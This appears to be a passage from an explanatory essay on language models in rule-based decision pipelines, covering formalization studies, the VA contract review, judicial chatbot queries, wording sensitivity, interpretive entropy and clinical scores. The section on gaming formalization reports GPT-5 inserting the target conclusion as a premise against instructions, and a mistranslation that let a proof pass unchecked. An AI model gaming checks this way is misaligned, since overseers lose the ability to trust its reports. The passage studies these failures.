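| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 58.6% |

The solver makes no logical mistakes, yet four of the five models did worse with it than when asked directly. Part of the reason is that even after three rounds of repair, between 6% and 29% of these four models' translations were unusable as code, while Claude's all ran. Other translations ran but contained premises the models had made up. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request added permissions and continuing obligations that are not in the clause.

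Wang and colleagues conclude that translation is the main bottleneck, but the models also made errors of inference. When asked to work out the solver's answer, they sometimes gave a definite verdict as if it came from the logic, even though the solver, run on the same statements, reached no definite answer. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the unusable inputs. Much less often, in 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, the models overlooked a constraint in the translation. A pipeline that actually runs its rule engine avoids both errors but still depends on the translation.

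When asked directly, the models treated an open question as established in 12% to 30% of all items, because they filled gaps with assumptions. The solver more often made the opposite error, leaving questions open because the translation lacked an assumption that a lawyer would have supplied.

The same gap exists in the home-care case. If the doctor writes that the applicant's daughter "comes by at weekends", condition C is met only if we assume that the daughter lives elsewhere and that nobody else lives in the house. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle an open question, and asking a lawyer whether to accept them. A caseworker could judge the assumption here, and the audit trail would then record it as a separate entry.

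### Valid proofs from unfaithful translations

A model that has to produce a proof might also distort the translation to make the proof work. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, using 303 general logic problems and two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models wrote their premises and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

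When the models translated and proved in a single pass, the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure when they could not prove what they were asked to prove, even when given a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Another model examined 124 wrong answers and judged the translation faithful in 95 (77%).

Lean had checked the proofs, so bad reasoning does not explain those 95. Kim and colleagues found seven problems with contradictory premises and one with an incorrect label. The model that judged the translations also missed some errors, such as DeepSeek-R1's translation of "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

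The researchers then locked the translation before the proof began, as a hybrid pipeline does. The accuracy of definite answers fell from 94–98% to 70–91%, and each model made a different kind of error. GPT-5 added premises during the proof in 107 cases, despite an instruction not to change them, and the added premise was most often the conclusion it had to prove. These additions are easy to find by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked translation, but it had sometimes mistranslated a premise.

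In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. The proof was valid and the answer matched the expected one, so neither the proof checker nor an accuracy score would reveal that the model had skipped a step.

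A rule engine would block GPT-5's shortcut, because the model cannot add premises after submitting the facts. The engine would not catch an earlier mistranslation, which someone can find only by comparing the recorded facts with the original text.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, used a model to read contracts in 2025. President Trump had ordered agencies that February to review their contracts within 30 days. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in June 2025 that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, was given the job of sorting the VA's contracts. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. Lavingia started on 17 March and, with the help of AI, had written a first version of his program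 by the next day.

The program called an OpenAI model twice for each contract. The first call extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel it. The program had no rule engine, so the criteria existed only as sentences in a prompt. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of more than 2,000 flagged contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement.

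Both calls received only the first 10,000 characters of a document, about 2,500 words. ProPublica noted in a separate analysis of the prompts that OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model for which the VA already had a contract. The opening pages of a contract contain little detail about the work, so the model often had to classify a service with almost no description of it.

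The first call also misread contract values. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the program had supplied an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model picked up an irrelevant number from the page. A quotation check would have passed any such number because it was in the document. The correct values were available in a public spending database, so this step did not need a model.

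For the second call, Lavingia mainly told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. The prompt gave examples of such care but no definition of "core medical/benefits" or "necessary consultant", and no way to recognise a reasonable price. It also listed work that VA staff could supposedly take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason. The model marked internet connections for VA offices as cancelable because they were several steps removed from clinical care. The prompt's only corrections for earlier mistakes concerned contracts the model had failed to flag, which pushed it towards more cancellations.

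In one case, the VA program's first call returned "not found" for every field, and the second flagged the contract anyway. The model's stated reason was that it had no evidence of essential medical work and assumed the services were administrative, so the program in effect counted missing information as a reason to cancel. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients and which the contract describes as critical safety devices. Model as Sensor would have handled this better, because fields that a model cannot find stay unknown and a rule that needs them is not applied.

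The extent of the resulting harm is uncertain. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall but gave no details. A contract's presence on the list does not prove that the VA cancelled it because of the model's output.

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said the department cancelled contracts only after several reviews by its own employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. He added that the VA would not end a contract for services to veterans, or for work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

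Lavingia acknowledged the program made mistakes, and partly blamed a lack of time and suitable tools. He said VA staff later corrected the wrong contract values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He had published a version of the code so outsiders could see how the department was thinking about cuts.

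Human reviewers can catch a misread contract if they have time to open it. VA employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract during an earlier round of DOGE cuts, before Lavingia arrived. An internal email limited each justification to 255 characters.

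## Deciding whether a vague condition is met

Suppose the model has read the doctor's letter correctly, and everyone agrees that the applicant washes and dresses herself five days a week but needs someone with her on the other two. The remaining question is whether that counts as "substantial help". A quotation check can't settle this, because nobody disputes the letter's contents. Courts face the same problem when the parties agree on what happened but not on whether a word in a contract or statute covers it. One American judge has tried asking chatbots such questions.

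### A trampoline and a robbery

James Snell built an in-ground trampoline in a customer's yard, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden edge. A child got hurt on it, and the family sued. Snell's insurance covered "landscaping", a word the policy did not define, and the insurer refused to defend him.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit spent hours on whether the job was landscaping. American courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary, everyday meaning, which they often look up in dictionaries. One dictionary limited landscaping to changes in plant cover, which would exclude walkways and lights. Another required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. The trampoline in the photographs did not look like landscaping to Newsom,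 but he could not explain why.

One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer included paths, fences and water features, and covered aesthetic and practical aims. They also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was that it could be, while Google Bard's was less definite. The answers did not affect the result, because the court ruled against Snell for stating on his insurance application that he did no work on playground equipment. Newsom described the queries in a separate opinion and suggested that judges consider chatbots as one aid among several.

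Newsom mainly argued that models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, so they should be able to predict how ordinary people use a word. He also thought the method could be more open than current practice. Judges can choose among several dictionary definitions and rarely explain their choice, whereas Newsom printed his queries and the answers, which is a better record than most judges keep. But like the home-care log, his record preserves the answer without showing whether it reflects how people talk.

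A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) held that a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him, a finding that increases the sentence. The court's earlier decisions required that result, but Newsom thought they were wrong and again asked chatbots what the phrase ordinarily means. He asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice and got two slightly different answers, which worried him because a printed dictionary does not change between readings.

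*The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, an article from the Washington think tank AEI, describes how Newsom resolved the worry about inconsistent answers. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each and found that the answers differed in phrasing but shared a common core. He argued that a survey of millions of Americans would also produce small differences, so an accurate picture of ordinary usage should include some variation.

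Differences in wording are acceptable in definitions, which two good dictionaries will also phrase differently, but a pipeline needs a verdict, and differences between verdicts matter more. The legal scholar Thomas Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's question, whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, 100 times. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68 answers were a plain yes, 18 said it could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and 14 said it could be under certain conditions. A rule engine cannot use "could be", so whoever writes the prompt has to decide how to treat the other 32 answers.

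The comparison with a survey is also doubtful. A chatbot draws each word from a list of candidates with different probabilities, and a setting called temperature determines how often it picks the less likely ones. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely word, so the variation in its answers would disappear even though the way Americans talk had not changed. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2025) takes this point from the legal scholar Jonathan Choi and concludes that researchers should look at the model's probabilities instead of its printed answers.

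### How much the wording of the question matters

Waldon and colleagues tried to reverse Newsom's results without asking an obviously loaded question. They used Ministral-8B, a small open model, and fixed its settings so that anyone could repeat the test. With Newsom's wording, the model gave much the same answers he had received. When the researchers then asked whether installing the trampoline was landscaping and added, "If not, what would you call it?", the model answered that it was not typically landscaping.

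Waldon and colleagues also changed the other question, asking what "kinds of meanings" people associate with "physically restrained". The model listed six, including a feeling of being held back emotionally or psychologically. This second reversal is less convincing, because asking for several meanings makes a longer list more likely. They present the exercise as a proof of concept because they had searched for wordings that would work, used one small model and took one answer from each prompt. It shows that a judge could get the answer they prefer by "prompt shopping", but not how often that would succeed.

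*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) measured how often wording changes the verdict. The researchers used 138 invented insurance disputes based on real policies. In one, a policy covers damage to a car's accessories, and the question is whether a GPS device in the car is an accessory. They put each dispute to GPT-4 and 14 open models, ranging from GPT-2 to versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

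They asked about each dispute in nine formats. Some only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or labeled the answers A and B. Others asked whether the customer was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that the customer was covered. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a perfectly consistent model would have given the same verdict all nine times. That happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute.

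This figure makes the best model, GPT-4, look worse than it was. GPT-4 accounted for five of the nine, and it gave the same verdict in at least seven formats for 125 of the 138 disputes. Some of the formats would confuse people too, such as asking whether you disagree that John is not covered, and the study has no human results on those formats. But awkward grammar does not fully explain the inconsistency, because even with the four most troublesome formats removed, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time. On the plainest question, three of the smaller models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

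Choi tested the effect of wording on a larger scale in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from an earlier article that had been optimistic about chatbots. Scher reports that GPT-4o sometimes went from complete confidence in one answer to complete confidence in the opposite one after a slight rewording. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may come from real differences between the questions.

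Unlike a judge who queries a model case by case, a council writes one prompt and uses it for every applicant, so nobody picks a wording to suit a particular case. But if that prompt favours "false", it does so for everyone, and the case logs will look consistent. The doctors' letters will still vary. Choi's paraphrases reworded the disputes as well as the questions, which suggests that two applicants with identical needs could get different findings because their doctors write differently.

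### How often models agree with people

A steady answer can still be wrong, so Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with people. In an earlier survey, more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had judged the same 138 disputes, with about 30 people judging each one. The researchers calculated the difference between the probabilities that a model assigned to "covered" and "not covered", then tested how well this difference predicted the share of people who had answered "covered".

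GPT-4 did best, with scores that accounted for 60% of the variation in human opinion on the plain yes-or-no question (R² = 0.60). When the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off, GPT-4's scores predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

GPT-4 got one dispute badly wrong. A home insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source, such as a burst pipe". A sculptor had filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. The question had directed attention to the words "internal source", which describe a bathtub, but people may have noticed that paint is not water. Similarly, a prompt that asks only about the word "substantial" could cause a model to overlook a difficulty with "needs".

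The best case for using models here comes from a study by Martínez, which Purushothama and colleagues discuss. The study compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and laypeople on disputes about ordinary meaning that American courts had already decided. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can track the lay consensus at least as reliably as the courts do. If judges are supposed to apply the public's understanding of a word and often get it wrong, it is reasonable to consult a tool that gets it wrong no more often.

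Purushothama and colleagues accept that their own results are broadly compatible with these figures, but reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a source that is wrong about a fifth of the time when there is no reliable way to tell when it is wrong. Close questions do not explain all of the errors, since GPT-4 missed 17% of the questions on which most people agreed.

People disagree about such questions too. Scher reports that when Choi asked eight models and 1,007 people the same questions, agreement was 0.285 among the people and 0.051 among the models, where zero is the level expected by chance. The human figure is low, so a council that replaced its caseworkers with a model would not be giving up unanimity. The models' figure matters more to a council choosing a supplier, because it suggests that the choice of model could decide many borderline cases.

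Most of these models are several generations old, and the percentages may not hold for their successors. Petersen and colleagues ran a newer test, with GPT-5 and fresh human judgments on similar disputes. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes of wording when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still did not correlate well with human opinion. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that commercial reasoning models were less stable and sometimes changed their answer when given the same prompt again. But their task was to predict which side should win a whole case, which involves far more than the meaning of a word. This evidence suggests that as models improve, their sensitivity to wording falls sooner than their disagreement with human readers.

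Waldon and colleagues say a huge amount of training text might not be enough because it includes dictionaries, textbooks and forum posts in which people talk *about* words. A chatbot asked for a definition may be imitating those instead of summarising how people use the word. In an experiment by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, models generally gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, but their answers could contradict those probabilities when they were asked directly whether a sentence was good English. Waldon and colleagues would therefore use a chatbot to find arguments that a judge has overlooked, and leave the verdict to the judge. In the home-care case, the model would list reasons for and against calling two days a week "substantial", and a caseworker would decide.

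### Whether a model can recognise an unclear text

Errors would matter less if a model could flag the doubtful cases for a person to decide. Scher tested this on eight decisions from 2023 to 2025 in which another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had ruled on whether a legal text was ambiguous. Scher had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 100 versions of the question in each case, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer each version with a number from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". Scher counted a text as ambiguous if the answers were scattered or near the middle, and as clear if they were close to either end.

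GPT-4 Turbo's results differed from the court's ruling in four of the eight cases, with errors in both directions:

- **A clear text that looked doubtful.** A statute covers federal officers with power to "execute searches, seize evidence, or make arrests", and the court held that it plainly includes airport screeners, who carry out searches. The model's answers clustered around 0, 50 and 100, with an average of 32. Scher suspects that it read the "or" as "and".
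- **A doubtful text that looked clear.** The court found it genuinely unclear whether a partnership that markets and sells its partners' farm commodities is carrying out "farming activity" under a crop insurance policy. The model's answers were almost all yes, with an average of 98.

Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the court's rulings are a debatable standard. In three of the eight, at least one judge disagreed with the majority about whether the text was ambiguous. Some prompts also left out material that the court used. In an extradition case, the judges studied the structure of the treaty and similar treaties, but the model received little more than the phrase "charged with". A fuller prompt might have changed that result.

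Even so, a pipeline that sent a case to a caseworker only when the model was unsure would have missed the crop insurance problem. A model asked about airport screeners just once might well have returned a confident 0 or 100, and its uncertainty showed only when the question was repeated.

### Measuring disagreement among reasonable readers

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, look for unclear rules by measuring how much a panel of readers disagrees. Each reader receives the same rule and the same conduct, and judges whether the conduct complies. A reader counts as reasonable if the method of interpretation relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical justification, and leads to a verdict without contradictions. The measure of disagreement is entropy. If $p_y$ is the share of readers who reach verdict $y$,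 then

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

Suppose ten readers consider the home-care applicant, and seven find that she needs substantial help while three find that she does not. The entropy is

$$H = -(0.7 \log_2 0.7 + 0.3 \log_2 0.3) \approx 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

| Split among ten readers | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.47 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.88 |
| 5 to 5 | 1 |

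The measure rises steeply at first, so a single dissenter raises it almost halfway to the maximum. Its value is the same whichever side has the majority.

He and colleagues applied this to 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models, which they reworded as rules of the form "Your response must...". A panel of five open models judged whether replies in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, followed each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85% of them.

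### Rewriting the rule

One remedy is to revise the text until its readers agree on what it means, much as an agency issues detailed regulations under a vague statute. To test this, He and colleagues prompted a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, to read each rule by twelve different methods. One method was to keep narrowly to the words, another was to read them broadly in light of their purpose, and the other ten came from more specific conventions that judges use. They then picked the five rules on which the twelve simulated readers disagreed most.

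A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the software kept those that reduced disagreement on a few difficult conversations. In a second version, the researchers trained the smaller model with a reward that rose with agreement and fell as the text moved further from the original. They tested the results on 5,000 conversations that neither version had used. The table gives the average entropy for each rule, and the rules are shortened there.

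| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and slavery | do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
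| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

One dissenter out of twelve in every conversation would produce the average of 0.413, though the real conversations are presumably a mix of unanimous and closely divided ones. After the rewriting, a lone dissenter in only about one conversation in twelve would produce the new average.

Part of the improvement probably came from changing what the rules require. The first three rewritten rules replace a duty to do something with a ban. A strict reader could find that a reply containing a soup recipe breaks the original torture rule, because it does nothing to oppose torture, but no reader would find that it condones torture. The two rules also differ in cases that matter, such as a reply that describes torture neutrally. Most of the seven people who compared the texts thought the chosen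 versions had not substantially changed the meaning. He et al. nevertheless use the torture rule as their example of how rewriting can shift meaning, and acknowledge that a rule applied more consistently may no longer express what its author intended.

The last two rows are harder to explain. "Reduce global risks and harm" is hardly more precise than "minimize overall threats", yet the disagreement almost vanished. The twelve readers were one model with twelve prompts, so the search may have found words that this model interprets consistently but that twelve people might still disagree about.

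The council could do the same with condition B. If the condition required help with washing or dressing "every day", every reader would refuse the applicant with two bad days a week. If it required help "on at least one day a week", every reader would accept her. Both versions have an entropy of zero, so the measure gives no reason to prefer either one. Choosing between them means deciding who should receive the allowance, and a program that searches for wording that readers agree on could make that choice without anyone at the council noticing.

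### Prescribing a method of interpretation

The other remedy leaves the rule unchanged and tells every reader to interpret it the same way. He et al. tested this on the panel of five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used the five rules that had divided the panel most, and compared prompts that each prescribed one of the twelve methods with a prompt that prescribed none.

Across the 5,000 conversations, disagreement was at or near its highest when the prompt prescribed no method. How much prescribing a method helped depended on the rule. Many methods helped with a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Since the two experiments used different rules and different panels, their results do not show which remedy works better.

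Without instructions, all five models tended to read rules broadly, though most read certain rules narrowly, including one against harming or offending non-western cultural traditions. If a council does not prescribe a method of interpretation, the model therefore applies one that the council did not choose, and that method may change when the council replaces the model. Prescribing a method would at least put the choice in a prompt that people can read and criticise. The choice would still affect applicants, because a narrow reading of "substantial" might exclude the applicant with two bad days while a broad one might include her.

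### Vague rules and poor readers

Entropy measures how much readers disagree but not why. GPT-4 Turbo's scattered answers about airport screeners would have produced a high score, even though the court thought the statute was clear. The court thought the policy in the farming case was unclear, but the model's nearly uniform answers would have scored close to zero. Entropy would also be exactly zero if every model in a panel made the same mistake.

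Sometimes competent readers disagree because the rule itself is unclear. In *Deleon*, Judge Rosenbaum of the Eleventh Circuit counted how other federal appeals courts had treated robbers who restrict a victim's movement with a gun but without physical contact or confinement. Five required something more to call this physical restraint, and four did not. The Eleventh Circuit's own precedents did not either, so the courts were divided five to five, which gives the maximum entropy of one bit. This leaves out one court that weighs five separate factors. The judges were experienced, had heard argument from both sides, and published their reasons. A model that returned a confident "true" or "false" on the same phrase would hide this disagreement in the law.

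If readers disagree because the prompt contains a double negative or leaves out part of the regulations, the council should fix the prompt. If careful people who have all the material still disagree, it should clarify the rule or have an official decide. He and colleagues note that legislators sometimes leave a text open on purpose, so that it can fit circumstances they did not foresee. "Substantial help" may be such a phrase, since no list of tasks and days would cover every illness. The council could then keep the wording and record the readers' split next to the finding. An applicant who saw "B: false, by 7 to 3" would know that her case was close and an appeal might be worth making.

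## Subjective items in clinical decision rules

Hospitals have used rules with vague conditions for decades, and medical researchers have often checked whether two people applying the same rule to the same patient get the same answer. A clinical decision rule is a short list of findings, usually with points attached, that a doctor uses to choose the next test or treatment. Most findings are facts such as age or pulse, but three widely used rules also depend on the doctor's opinion of the case.

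### Three points for an opinion

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. It can kill, and its symptoms resemble those of many milder conditions. A CT scan usually shows the clot but exposes the patient to radiation and an injected dye. Doctors therefore use the Wells score to decide who should go straight to a scan and who should first have a D-dimer blood test. If the D-dimer result is normal, a clot is very unlikely.

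| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in the leg | 3 |
| **Another diagnosis is less likely than embolism** | **3** |
| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 |
| Recent surgery or immobility | 1.5 |
| Earlier clot in a leg or lung | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
| Cancer | 1 |

*The use of clinical decision rules for pulmonary embolism* (Al Dandan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes the version with a single cut-off. A patient with 4 points or fewer counts as unlikely to have an embolism and has the blood test. If the result is normal, doctors do not investigate further. A patient with more than 4 points has the scan.

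Suppose a woman arrives short of breath with a pulse of 110 and none of the other physical findings or risk factors. Her pulse scores 1.5. If the doctor thinks pneumonia is at least as likely as an embolism, her total stays at 1.5 and she has the blood test. If the doctor thinks an embolism is the likeliest explanation, her total is 4.5 and she goes to the scanner. More generally, if $s$ is the total from the other six items, the doctor's opinion changes the next test whenever

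$$1 < s \le 4$$

If a patient has any one of a fast pulse, recent surgery or an earlier clot, the clinician's opinion decides the rule's result. A log would record that opinion as "true" or "false", just as it would record the pulse.

Much of the Wells score's predictive power may come from a single subjective item, which asks whether pulmonary embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) includes a study of 607 emergency patients that compared doctors' answers to this item alone with the full score. The doctors thought another diagnosis was at least as likely in 73% of patients, and 6.3% of those patients had an embolism. The full score put 74% of patients at 4 or below, and 5.5% of those had one. The difference could easily be chance, so the other six items added little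 to the doctors' judgment in this study.

The opinion is also hard to reconstruct afterwards. Al Dandan and colleagues used the records of 353 patients scanned for suspected embolism at a Saudi teaching hospital to calculate each Wells score, without looking at the test results. By their count, 119 scans (33.7%) broke the rule, because the patient scored 4 or less and had either no D-dimer test or a normal one. The subjective item might explain this, since the treating doctors could have held an opinion that the investigators scored differently. When the investigators gave all patients the item's three points, they found that doctors had still skipped a recommended D-dimer test in 18.7% of cases.

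Some of these doctors clearly were not following the rule, and Al Dandan and colleagues suggest that crowding and free, fast scans may be why. But nearly half of the apparent violations would not be violations if the doctors thought an embolism was the most likely diagnosis. Embolisms were also about as common in the group whose reconstructed scores were "unlikely" (18.5%) as in the "likely" group (19.0%). This may be partly because the study included only patients whose doctors had been worried enough to order a scan.

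### A precondition outside the checklist

The pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC) are meant to spare some patients even the blood test. A doctor checks for eight things: age of 50 or over, a pulse of 100 or more, low blood oxygen, swelling in one leg, coughing up blood, recent surgery or injury, an earlier clot, and hormone use. If none applies, the patient needs no tests for embolism.

None of the eight PERC criteria calls for much judgment, but the rule is only for patients whose doctor already thinks the risk of pulmonary embolism is low. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026), an emergency physician in Chile, programs the rule with exactly those eight inputs and meets the precondition by generating low-risk test patients. In a hospital, the same program could clear a patient whose doctor strongly suspected an embolism, and the log would show eight correct findings and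 a correctly applied rule.

Figures in the review by Sanders and colleagues show why the precondition matters. The same eight answers are much less reassuring about a patient from a high-risk group. In one large study, 7% of all patients had an embolism, as did 1.3% of those PERC cleared. In another study, the figures were 30% and 5.4%. The checklist was no worse at detecting embolisms in the second study, where it caught 99% of them, compared with 96% in the first. But it cleared only about 75 people in the second study, and 4 of them had an embolism. In the first, it cleared nearly 2,000, and about 25 had one.

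Al Dandan and colleagues found something similar in a small study of 353 patients. Of the 49 with none of the eight findings, 3 (6.1%) had an embolism. Their doctors had sent them all for a scan, so they presumably had not considered the risk low, and PERC is meant only for patients whose doctors consider the risk low.

### How often two people agree on a HEART score

The HEART score is for patients with chest pain who may be having a heart attack. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five components: history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, and 7 or more high. Doctors can usually send low-risk patients home without further heart tests.

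The history component of the HEART score is the doctor's impression of the patient's story. Hawati, Binobaid and colleagues (2025) give the original definitions in *Evaluation of Providers' Assessment of Clinical History When Using the HEART Score*. A story with only features typical of heart pain, such as pain that comes on with exercise, scores 2. A story with no such features scores 0, and a mixture scores 1. Most real stories are probably mixtures to some degree, so the doctor has to decide how much untypical detail to ignore when giving a 2, or how faint a typical feature must be to give a 0.

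The largest recent comparison of two raters is a Dutch study, *Performance of the HEART Score in pre-hospital settings* (Azzahhafi, Chan Pin Yin and colleagues, 2026). Ambulance crews scored 331 patients, and emergency physicians then scored the same patients in hospital without seeing the crews' results. The intraclass correlation was 0.653 (1 means the two sets of ratings match perfectly), which the researchers call moderate. Agreement was lowest for history and ECG.

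The crews and physicians disagreed about whether 75 of the 331 patients were low-risk. The physicians moved 20 patients out of the low-risk group and 55 into it. Among the 86 patients the crews had scored as low-risk, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.16, but this overstates the disagreement because the narrow range of scores in that group lowers the correlation.

Four of those 86 patients (4.7%) were having heart attacks, which is above the 2% that hospitals often accept when discharging people early. The physicians' low-risk group was larger, with 121 patients, of whom 2 (1.7%) had a heart attack. Azzahhafi and colleagues think different scores for history or ECG, or a more sensitive troponin test, could have prevented two of the four misses.

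The physicians had a more sensitive troponin test and may have known more about the patient, so their better result may not reflect better judgment. The troponin test can't explain why the raters differed on history and ECG, but fuller information might. Some raters made mistakes even in scoring age, which requires no judgment, although correcting these mistakes moved only four patients across the cutoff.

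*HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians* (Mosley, Davis and Truax, 2025) avoided some of these problems by comparing doctors who were treating the same patient in the same department. A supervising physician and a trainee each wrote down a score before discussing the case. In 14 of 75 pairs (18.7%), one doctor's score was 3 or below and the other's was above 3, so whether the patient counted as low-risk depended on which doctor's score was used.

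The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 for this comparison. Kappa is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree. The published counts imply a higher figure. The supervisors put 27 patients at 3 or below and the trainees put 23 there, so chance alone would give 55% agreement, and the doctors actually agreed on 81%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.81 - 0.55}{1 - 0.55} \approx 0.58$$

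The 0.26 may measure how often the doctors gave exactly the same total, which matters less to the patient. Mosley and colleagues conclude that agreement was "good". That seems generous when the doctors disagreed about which side of the cutoff almost one patient in five was on, but the agreement is less bad than 0.26 suggests.

For the last 25 pairs, the doctors had a standard form that spelled out the scoring. The share of split pairs fell from 24% to 8%, but with so few patients the drop could be due to chance. The doctors also recorded each component separately on the form. They disagreed most on ECG, which the trainee scored higher in 7 of the 25 cases, and next most on history, which the trainee scored higher in 6. Mosley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which supervisors and trainees agreed 78% of the time and differed most often on history.

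Hawati and colleagues looked for irrelevant influences on the history score. They gave short written cases to 523 physicians in Saudi Arabia and compared the answers with the original definitions. When the cases contrasted a patient in marked distress with one in mild distress, 39% of the physicians scored history too high and 19% too low. When the cases contrasted poorer and richer patients, 69% scored it too low. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper's text and tables are inconsistent in places and a fifth of the physicians named age as the most subjective part of HEART. Still, the definition of the history score includes neither distress nor wealth, and a log that stores only "history: 1" can't show whether either affected the score.

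### What the rules achieve anyway

A rule can contain a lot of opinion and still predict well. HEART's inventors wanted a score that doctors could remember and add up in their heads, according to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* (Ashburn, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021), and they did not derive it from a statistical analysis. Yet *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* reports that within six weeks, 0.9% of low-risk, 12% of moderate-risk and 65% of high-risk patients had a heart attack, had a procedure to reopen or bypass arteries, or died. In a later Dutch trial with 3,648 patients, 2.0% of those classed as low-risk by HEART had a serious cardiac event within six weeks.

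It is less certain that such rules do better than a doctor without one. Sanders and colleagues found 31 studies, covering 13 conditions, that applied a rule and clinical judgment to the same patients. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of diagnoses. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, and in those two it also raised more false alarms. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, Guangmei Wang, Wen Zheng and colleagues found that doctors at their hospital safely discharged many more patients by ordinary judgment than HEART would have allowed.

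These comparisons are weaker evidence against rules than they seem. In most of the studies, the doctors filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, which may have improved their judgment. Researchers usually calculated the rule's result themselves, so the studies tested rules as replacements for doctors, whereas hospitals mostly use them as aids. 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

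Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to thresholds. A doctor who fears missing an embolism will order more scans than one who worries about radiation, and neither has to state a threshold. The Wells cut-off of 4 is published, so a hospital can count the embolisms it misses and adjust the cut-off. The review also cites older research which found that statistical formulas consistently outperformed experts at combining the same information. That supports using a rule to add up the score, even when a person has to judge some of the items.

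### Language models that fill in the scores

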